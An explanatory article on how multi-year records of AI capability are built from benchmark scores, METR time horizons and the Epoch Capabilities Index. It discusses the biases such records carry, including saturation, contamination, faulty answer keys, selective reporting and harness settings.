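# Multi-year records of AI model capability: how they are built from benchmark scores, training compute and release dates, and where they are biased

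## Why a record over several years has to be constructed

A multi-year record of AI capability is a table that lists AI models by release date and gives each one a capability score. Forecasters use such records to project how capable models will be in a few years, and safety researchers use them to watch for a sudden acceleration. Research groups have to construct the record from many tests because new models reach the top of most tests within a year or two. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public scale maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps a different record that expresses capability as a length of time.

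### How a benchmark wears out

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, is a general-knowledge test of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right.

A score of this kind separates two models only when both get some tasks right and some wrong. Epoch AI explains that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, while a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's original GPT and its much more capable successor GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The later OpenAI models o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older commonsense test.

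Benchmark scores become less informative well before they reach 100%. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. On a standard logistic curve, the same gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 73% raises a score of 98.2% only to 99.3%. On a test of 43 problems, that 1.1-point increase is about half a problem, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so near its maximum that its scores no longer distinguish between them. The useful range can be narrower than 0% to 100%, since guessing earns about 25% on four-option questions and errors in a benchmark can keep the maximum score below 100%.

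When FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that collection, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Ho and colleagues fitted their scale later that year. Tier 4 was among the most difficult benchmarks they included, and they judged the hardest of these to be well beyond any existing model. In September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI had replaced the original problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026.

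Benchmarks are short-lived partly because models improve quickly. Developers can also tune a model to do well on a particular benchmark without making it better in general, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so its score may rise faster than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Capability, release date and training compute

A capability series is a table that lists each model's capability value, release date and, where an estimate exists, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The three columns support different kinds of inference, and a series is interesting mainly because it lets readers combine them.

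The capability column alone lets a reader rank models that never took the same test. With release dates added, analysts can also fit a trend over time. They usually fit it to the record-setting models, meaning those with a higher value than every model before them, because a small, cheap model released today is little evidence of how far the field has advanced. The slope of the trend line measures the speed of progress, and extending the line gives a naive forecast. A bend in the line would be evidence that progress had sped up or slowed down.

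Analysts can use data on training compute to investigate why capability rises over time. If a laboratory matches the capability of a two-year-old model with a tenth of the training compute, something other than compute must have improved. Researchers call this fall in the compute needed for a given capability algorithmic progress. To measure it, they need old and new models on one scale, which a short-lived benchmark doesn't provide. Ho and colleagues note that the scarcity of long-run benchmark data had held back earlier estimates.

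The capability column is the hardest to fill. A measure used over several years has to distinguish among the weak models of the early years and among the strong models of today, and its unit must stay the same throughout. None of the five serious candidates fully meets both requirements.

### One benchmark, or an index with changing tests

A single fixed benchmark has the advantage of measuring every model in the same unit. Anyone who still has access to an old model can run the test on it, so the record can extend back as far as working copies survive. But the benchmark's range of difficulty is too narrow for a record over several years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the usual chart of AI benchmarks as a row of separate rising curves, each on its own scale, with no way of joining them into one. A test with a very wide range of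 difficulty would last longer, but no single existing benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025.

One way to deal with saturation is to average several benchmarks and replace the saturated ones. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this with its Intelligence Index, which it revises in numbered versions. The revisions keep the index useful for choosing among current models, but scores from different versions are not directly comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3 because the tests had become harder. A table that copied scores as they were published would rank a later model with 58 on version 4.3 below Astra's 61, although that model would lead Astra by five points on the same version.

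Statisticians who compile price indices handle a similar break by pricing the old and new baskets in the same month and linking the two series. An AI index could do the same with models scored on both versions, but the link is weak when many versions separate two models. Re-running every model on the newest version does not help with the oldest ones, most of which would score near zero. Such an index therefore goes back only as far as its publisher has scored older models on the current tests, and it is useful only as far back as those models get some tasks right.

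### Ratings from head-to-head votes

Unlike percentage scores, ratings from contests have no maximum. On Chatbot Arena, which Zheng and colleagues described in 2023, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A formula like those used by chess federations then converts the votes into Elo ratings. In the standard version, a model with a 400-point lead should win about ten times as often as it loses. Two models can be compared without ever meeting if a chain of common opponents connects them, so a 2026 model can be rated against a 2023 model long after the older one was withdrawn.

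The Chatbot Arena record cannot start before 2023, when people began to vote there, and it needs a constant supply of new votes. Ho and colleagues list the cost of crowdsourcing as a disadvantage. The larger problem is probably that the ratings measure preference. If both answers are right, or if the visitor cannot check either, tone and length may decide the vote. As models improve, this is true of more and more everyday requests, and the ratings of good models would then bunch together for reasons largely unrelated to their ability on hard problems. The requests also change from year to year, which changes what a rating point means.

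### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, normally 50% or 80%. It does not measure how long the model itself can work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

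METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and has them attempt the tasks. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. (For some tasks METR has to use an expert's estimate instead.) Each AI model then gets six attempts at every task, inside a harness, which is the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* the model's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success has the form

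$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half.

The original suite combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide range of lengths. One set consisted of 66 software tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds each. RE-Bench, at the long end, consisted of research-engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the whole suite ran from 1 second to 16 hours. That range was wide enough to put models from 2019 onwards on one chart. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The last figure is more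 than 1,400 times the first, a larger change than a percentage score could show.

The measure has become less reliable at its upper end. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies at or beyond the edge of the data, and a few changed results can move it a long way. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is over a year of progress, so it was hard to tell from the interval whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for the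 long ones are more often guesses.

When METR (2026) announced the enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, it already said that few of the tasks were still beyond the latest models. On May 8, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. So the time horizon saturates too, but later than an ordinary benchmark because its tasks cover such a wide range.

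The remedy is a harder suite, and METR published one in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes additional tasks that should take humans far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Long tasks take a lot of work to calibrate, since three successful human attempts at a 100-hour task would take 300 hours of professional work. Open-ended tasks are hard to score because a person has to judge the result. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, even though the models continued to improve fast on work that a program can check. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that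 these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Even below the ceiling, equal multiples of time need not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, and close to proportional to the logarithm elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 on Lee's list falls within the flat range, which may account for some of the apparent speed of progress in those years.

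The tasks are also mostly software work, self-contained and automatically scored, and the human times are those of someone new to the code. METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, but at very different absolute levels. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. Models reached 80% success on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam's own adjustment), while he expected horizons 41 and 33 times as long. He based those expectations on a rule of thumb that uses ECI scores, not on METR's measurements. People who know a code base may also be up to ten times as fast as newcomers, which would account for much of the difference. A constant gap would not change the trend over time. Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more for a long record, but it rests largely on a few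 months of data from one company.

### A fitted scale over many benchmarks

METR pays people to find out how hard each task is. The remaining approach estimates difficulty from the AI scores themselves. If several models took both benchmark A and benchmark B, and all of them did worse on B, then B is harder, and the results show roughly by how much. The models that took both benchmarks make it possible to put a model that took only A and another that took only B on the same scale, which is called stitching. A program estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, by looking for the values that best reproduce the known scores.

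Educational testing has long used this idea. Pupils in different years sit different exams, and a mark of 70 on a hard exam may show more ability than 80 on an easy one. Frederic Lord, Georg Rasch and others developed item response theory in the 1950s and 1960s to deal with this. It assigns an ability to each pupil and a difficulty to each question, and treats the chance of a right answer as an S-shaped function of ability minus difficulty. Exams that share some questions can then be scored on the same scale. Ho and colleagues take the same approach, treating AI models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions.

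*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) provides important evidence on whether a single scale makes sense for AI models. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size or training compute. Researchers normally obtain one by training a family of models at several sizes, which few can afford. Ruan and colleagues instead collected the scores of 77 existing models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted averages of the scores that capture most of the variation between models. One such average, in effect a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97%.

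They also compared general ability with training compute. Within each family it rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), which they wrote as

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log(C_m) + \nu_f$$

where *S* is the capability of model *m*, *C* its training compute, and θ and ν are constants for its family *f*. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. This is already most of what an estimate of algorithmic progress requires, except that the analysis compared families and did not follow them through time.

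Ho and colleagues say their method needs fewer assumptions because it assumes no relation between capability and training compute, release date or human task length. Ruan and colleagues' method is less different than this suggests, since they too computed their components from benchmark scores alone and only afterwards checked them against compute. Avoiding such assumptions matters for a historical record, because if the fitting procedure assumed that capability grows steadily with time, a steady trend in the result would prove very little. Ho and colleagues put in no dates and still found that capability had risen roughly in a straight line, so the line is a finding about the models and the benchmarks.

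The practical difference between the two methods probably matters more. Ruan and colleagues needed scores for nearly every model on nearly every test, and they filled in less than 1% of them. That is feasible for open models from one period but not across several years, because nobody runs the newest models on tests they would find too easy, or the oldest on tests they would fail completely. Ho and colleagues worked with only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their S-shaped curve also allows for saturation, whereas Ruan and colleagues treated benchmark scores as straight-line functions of capability.

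A fitted scale takes little work to build because the scores already exist, and new benchmarks can be added as old ones saturate without changing the unit. Epoch AI's ECI now combines 41 benchmarks. The scale reaches back as far as shared benchmarks connect the models. The models in the 2025 paper include GPT-4 and Meta's first LLaMA family, both from early 2023, while METR's chart begins in 2019.

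The weakness of stitching is that it depends entirely on which benchmarks exist and which models took them. Flaws in the benchmarks, such as bad questions and narrow subject matter, carry over into the capability values. If few models took both the old and the new benchmarks, the link between the early and late years is weak. The newest benchmarks are the least certain part of the scale, because most models score close to zero on them and a score near zero fits almost any high difficulty. Ho and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest ones for this reason. Stitching also cannot fully overcome saturation, because the fit could not separate the best models if they had nearly full marks on every benchmark in the collection.

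## Collecting the scores: which models, tests and results to include

A fitted scale starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Whoever compiles the table has to decide which models and benchmarks to list, which result to keep when a model has several on the same benchmark, and how many scores a model needs to get a value on the scale. Ho and colleagues had scores for about a fifth of the cells, or an average of seven benchmarks per model. The empty cells follow a pattern that can affect the trend.

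### Which benchmarks

Ho and colleagues took their benchmarks from Epoch AI's public collection, which prioritizes tests that represent economically valuable work, that many researchers use, and that the best models have not yet saturated. Epoch AI runs five of the tests itself with a consistent set-up. Scores for the rest come from outside sources, which often use different harnesses for different models.

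A leaderboard of current models can favor unsaturated tests, but a historical record also needs easier ones to measure early models. Epoch AI therefore added older benchmarks and copied the scores from the model cards and technical reports that developers publish with their models. It left out Elo-style ratings because the fit requires scores between 0 and 1. When a benchmark had several measures, Ho and colleagues used the one closest to a percentage of correct answers. For Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, this was the share of tasks a model solved without guidance.

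The resulting mix leans towards mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Three of the five tests that Epoch AI runs itself are mathematics tests (FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, an American school competition). The other two are GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). The fit treats each benchmark as a unit, so a subject with more tests has more weight. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information.

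If models have improved faster at mathematics than at other work, this lean towards mathematics makes general progress look faster than it was. This is a plausible inference for the period since late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When Ho and colleagues refitted their scale on 100 random selections of the benchmarks, the median rate of progress was almost the same as with the full set, though the 95% interval ran from about 20% below that median to nearly 20% above it. The stable median doesn't rule out this bias, because a random selection from a collection heavy in mathematics will usually be heavy in mathematics too.

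### Which models, and which of their results

Ho and colleagues focused on highly cited models not heavily optimised for one benchmark. They left out, for example, the many agents built specifically for SWE-bench Verified. Such an agent seldom has scores on other tests, so it does little to connect the benchmarks, and its one high score would give it an unrepresentative capability estimate. Just over half of the 179 models meet Epoch AI's criteria for a notable model, such as more than 5,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million or more than a million monthly users.

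Selecting for prominence probably does little to distort a trend through the record-setting models, because a model that sets a record tends to attract attention. But an average over all the listed models would describe each year's successful models and leave out the failures.

When a model had several scores on the same benchmark, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. But they listed many models with their thinking level, such as GPT-5 at "high", and treated a model at a given level as a separate entry. According to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*, the ECI now gives each model a single value based on its strongest results across all settings.

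It is reasonable to take the best result, because a poor score may come from a bad prompt or a failed harness, and a record of capability should reflect what a model can do when set up properly. But the highest of several noisy results is too high on average. If four settings are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the four will exceed the model's true score by about 2 points on average, while a single result would be unbiased. Evaluators now try leading models at several thinking levels and in several harnesses, so choosing the best result probably inflates recent models' scores a little more than those of older models.

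### How many scores a model needs

Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this requirement, most values stayed similar, but more models had implausibly high or low values.

The paper's rule simply counts scores, including those on saturated tests, so a model with 96%, 97%, 98% and 99% on four easy tests would pass. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalization. Once a model qualifies, Epoch AI includes all its scores, even those outside that range.

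The stricter rule gives more reliable values, but it may leave gaps at both ends of the record. An early model may score below 0.1 on most tests, and a new record-setting model may score above 0.9 on most of them. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would not count towards the four. If saturation became widespread, the strongest models could not enter the series until harder tests were available, and progress would seem to pause until then. The record does not yet show such a pause.

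### Why the empty cells are not random

In practice, a score is missing because somebody decided not to run a test or not to publish the result. Those decisions can bias the capability estimates, whereas randomly missing scores would only make them less precise.

Developers make many of these decisions. If a company tests a model on ten benchmarks and publishes only the six best scores, the model's fitted value will be too high even if all six scores are accurate. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick, and it offsets this with its own runs and with independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

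Epoch AI has also compared developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond with its runs of the same models. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 84.8% in Epoch AI's runs. Alibaba reported 71.1% for Qwen 3, against 70.7%, and Mistral reported 48.6% for a version of Mistral Large, against 51.3%. Chance could account for each of these gaps. Some gaps are larger. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to settings. The comparison gives reason to trust the scores that developers publish, at least for one benchmark and one model per company, but it doesn't show how those models did on tests that developers left out of their reports.

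Selective reporting probably matters most just after a release, when many of the model's scores come from its developer. The newest point in a series is therefore likely to start too high and fall as independent results come in. The early part of the record may also be too high, since Epoch AI took its older benchmark scores from developers. If both ends are too high, the errors would partly cancel in the slope, but nobody can tell by how much without the unpublished results.

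Evaluators also choose which models to test. Epoch AI concentrates on models that may be at the frontier, which helps when fitting a trend to record-setting models. This focus is less helpful for measuring algorithmic progress, because some of the best evidence comes from small models that match the leading models of a year or two earlier. If the small models have no scores, the compute needed for a given capability will probably seem to have fallen more slowly than it did.

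Evaluators rarely run old models on new tests, and some old models are no longer available. This mainly makes comparisons between early and late years less precise. It may also slightly inflate capability estimates for recent models, because the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The first model to do well on one of them may then be rated too highly until other models succeed and the difficulty estimate falls. The size of this effect is unclear.

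Ho and colleagues excluded data from before 2023 from their main analysis because they had only about 100 scores, from a handful of models released from 2019 to 2022. When they included these models, the estimated rate of progress fell from 0.55 to 0.42 capability units per year, on a scale where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart. Starting the record in 2023 therefore makes the average rate about 30% higher. This isn't necessarily a bias, since progress may really have been slower in the early years, but with so few scores it is hard to distinguish a slow start from poorly estimated early values.

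### Which errors change the trend

Even a full table would contain distorted scores. A distortion's effect depends on whether it changes with release date. Raising every model's score by three points leaves the ranking and the trend unchanged, but adding one point to 2023 models and four points to 2026 models makes the trend over those three years too steep by one point per year.

A test's flaws matter for their effect on the fitted value, and the same flaw can affect old and new models differently. For instance, a wrong answer key lowers a model's score only on problems the model would otherwise have gotten right, so strong models, which are mostly recent, lose more points than weak ones.

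### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model can answer from memory instead of using the skill the test was meant to measure.

SWE-bench Verified is particularly exposed. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code and has to write a fix that passes a set of hidden tests. Because the projects are public, the programmers' own fixes are public too.

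OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for contamination. For each problem, GPT-5 received the official solution and had up to 15 turns to elicit task-specific details from three other models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Other models judged how much each one revealed and, in the strongest cases, checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem report for some problems, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's identification number alone.

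OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. The 31 problems account for 6 percentage points of the model's score. That is the most that memorization could have added on these problems, since some of the successes may have been good guesses. OpenAI did not estimate how much contamination had raised scores overall.

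Contamination is probably worse in later models, which would make the trend too steep. Once a benchmark is popular, people discuss its problems and publish solutions, so later models have more chances to learn them. This difference may be smaller for SWE-bench Verified, because many of the original repairs were online years before the benchmark existed, so older models could have trained on them too.

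Test administrators can reduce the problem by keeping questions private. Most of FrontierMath is unpublished, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to part of it that other developers do not. This access makes OpenAI's scores harder to compare with those of other developers, though it does not show that the company trained on the problems. A model can also find answers during the test, so in its runs of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution.

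### Training for the type of task

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without training it on any of the test questions. If the benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions or school-level word problems, the developer can train the model on thousands of similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading, though they do not regard it as cheating.

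They corrected for this by training every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, newer models had done better than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. Most of that advantage disappeared after the extra training, which suggests that much of the apparent improvement had come from task-relevant training that the older models could also have had.

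This kind of training can distort a capability series, because the amount of it varies with release date and its effect is easy to mistake for algorithmic progress. A model trained on word problems does get better at solving them, but its higher score is not evidence of a similar gain on tasks that the developer did not train for.

The size of this effect on a scale built from dozens of benchmarks is less certain. Ho and colleagues looked for it by comparing benchmarks that developers report with ones they do not, and found a small difference that chance could explain. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are more aggressively tuned to benchmarks than proprietary ones. If so, the series understates the gap between the two groups. The trend through record-setting models would be less affected if proprietary models hold most of the records.

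### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

OpenAI's audit also examined the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. The company selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix need not have. One test, for example, required a function name that the problem description never gave. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

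These roughly 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, even if every other problem were sound. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the faulty tests may have caused most of the apparent slowdown.

The audit's figure is well above earlier ones. Epoch AI had called the benchmark's error rate relatively low, and its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives its previous estimate as 5–10%. Part of the difference may be because the groups counted different things as faults.

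FrontierMath had a similar issue. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI published a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

If a model's right answers fall evenly across sound and faulty problems, an error rate of 42% would lower the score of a weak model that can solve 10% of them by about 4 percentage points. A strong model that can solve 90% would lose about 38 points and score 52%. Wrong answer keys therefore make recent progress look slower than it was, which biases the trend in the opposite direction from contamination. The two errors may not cancel, since they affect different benchmarks in different years. The capability values may not shift as much as the scores, depending on how the fit treats a maximum score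 below 100%.

When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts. Stable rankings are reassuring for anyone choosing between models, but a trend depends on the gaps between scores, which can change even when the rankings don't. Combining first-version scores for old models with second-version scores for new ones would also create a jump that doesn't reflect any improvement in the models. Epoch AI has avoided this for a selection of notable models by adding second-version scores for them.

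Faulty tests can also pass bad work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the original software projects reviewed repairs that had passed the automatic tests, and would have rejected many of them. The review covered three of the 12 projects and 95 of the 500 problems. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find errors of this kind, because it started from problems that a model often failed.

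Audits of this depth are expensive, so most benchmarks in a large collection have not had one. Stanford's *Researchers work to squash ‘fantastic bugs’ hidden in AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that a Stanford team reviewed thousands of benchmarks and found that 5% could have serious flaws. That percentage is not comparable to the FrontierMath figure, which refers to problems within one benchmark. But expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems and other experts vetted them, so the flaws found there suggest that careful construction does not guarantee an error-free benchmark.

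### The harness and the thinking budget

A score describes a model with a particular harness and thinking budget (how much it may reason before acting). Changing either can affect the score more than a year of progress would.

The clearest case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions that an AI needs with the number that people needed. In September 2026 the organisation behind it published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the lower figure comes from its Standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The higher one comes from a Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the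 conversation when it grows long. The scores varied with the thinking budget as well:

| Thinking budget | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, the model did worse with a low thinking budget than with none, so someone compiling a record cannot assume that more thinking always helps. In the Provider Adapter harness, the budget made almost no difference, but every score was above 96%, which left little room for a difference.

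OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

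Comparing scores from different harnesses has already produced a misleading trend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts of Astra's launch, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The gain on that harness is still large, but 37 points smaller than the reported one. A rule that always takes a model's best result would repeat the mistake whenever the older model had no score in the better harness.

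Harnesses can bias a trend in either direction. If evaluators improve the harness and test only new models in it, better software around the model will look like progress in the model. If they keep a plain harness for years, they may put recent models at a disadvantage, because developers now train models to rely on features that the old harness lacks. A fixed harness isolates the model better, while each developer's preferred harness better reflects what its users can do. ARC Prize now publishes both results with separate labels, so anyone compiling a record can keep two separate series.

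Re-running older models is the best protection, though it is expensive. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models and removed the earlier results from its default chart. Some variation will remain even after re-running. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which summarises an analysis by Epoch AI, reports that the widest swings came from the API provider, the company whose servers run the model for the tester. These differences probably add more noise than bias, because there is no obvious reason for them to grow with release date, as there is for the effect of harness improvements.

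### What to record with each score

Many of these problems are manageable later if the compiler has kept enough information to separate comparable scores from the rest. For each score, a useful record includes:

- the exact version of the model and its thinking budget;
- the version of the benchmark, the part used (public or private), and the number of problems counted. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI counts 484 problems, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet;
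- the measure, the number of runs and the standard error;
- the harness and its version, the tools and token limits, and the API provider;
- who ran the test, and whether they would have published a poor result;
- the date of the test, and the date when the problems or their solutions first became public;
- any later audit or correction of the benchmark;
- every other result for the same model on the same benchmark, with a mark on the one that enters the fit.

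## Fitting one capability scale to many benchmarks

Once the scores are in a table, a program can estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. It needs an equation that predicts a score from those three quantities.

### The equation

Ho and colleagues use the equation

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

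The left side is the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*, as a fraction between 0 and 1. *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α sets how sharply the score rises with capability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, a model two units above it 88%, and a model one unit below it 27%.

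A benchmark's slope depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of the others, so scores climb from low to high over a short range of capability. A mixture of easy and very hard tasks gives a shallower slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at ECI 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Rising from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can separate models over a wider range of capability.

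Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. Each definition depends on the other, so capability and difficulty are solved for together from the scores, like the unknowns in simultaneous equations. A small example shows how this works.

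### How a shared model joins two tests

Suppose that models A and B took test 1, models B and C took test 2, and both tests have a slope of 1.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not taken | 73% |

Let the difficulty of test 1 be 0. A scored 50% on it, so A's capability is also 0, and B's 88% puts B at 2. B scored 27% on test 2, which puts B one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty of test 2 is 3. C scored 73% on it, one unit above the difficulty, so C's capability is 4. A and C share no test, but the equation predicts that C would score 98% on test 1 and that A would score 5% on test 2.

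This result depends on the assumed slopes. If the slope of test 2 is 0.5, B's 27% puts it two units below the difficulty instead of one, so the difficulty becomes 4 and C, two units above it, moves to 6. The gap between A and C grows by half, although the scores are the same. With only B to connect the tests, C's capability is 2 + 2/α, where α is the slope of test 2, and every positive slope reproduces the scores perfectly.

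One shared model is therefore not enough, because its single score on test 2 can't determine both that test's difficulty and its slope. A second shared model can help. Model A, for example, would score about 5% on test 2 if the slope is 1 and about 12% if it is 0.5. But on a test with 43 problems, that is the difference between two right answers and five, which could easily be luck. Linking the tests reliably takes several shared models that differ in ability and score well away from 0% and 100% on both tests.

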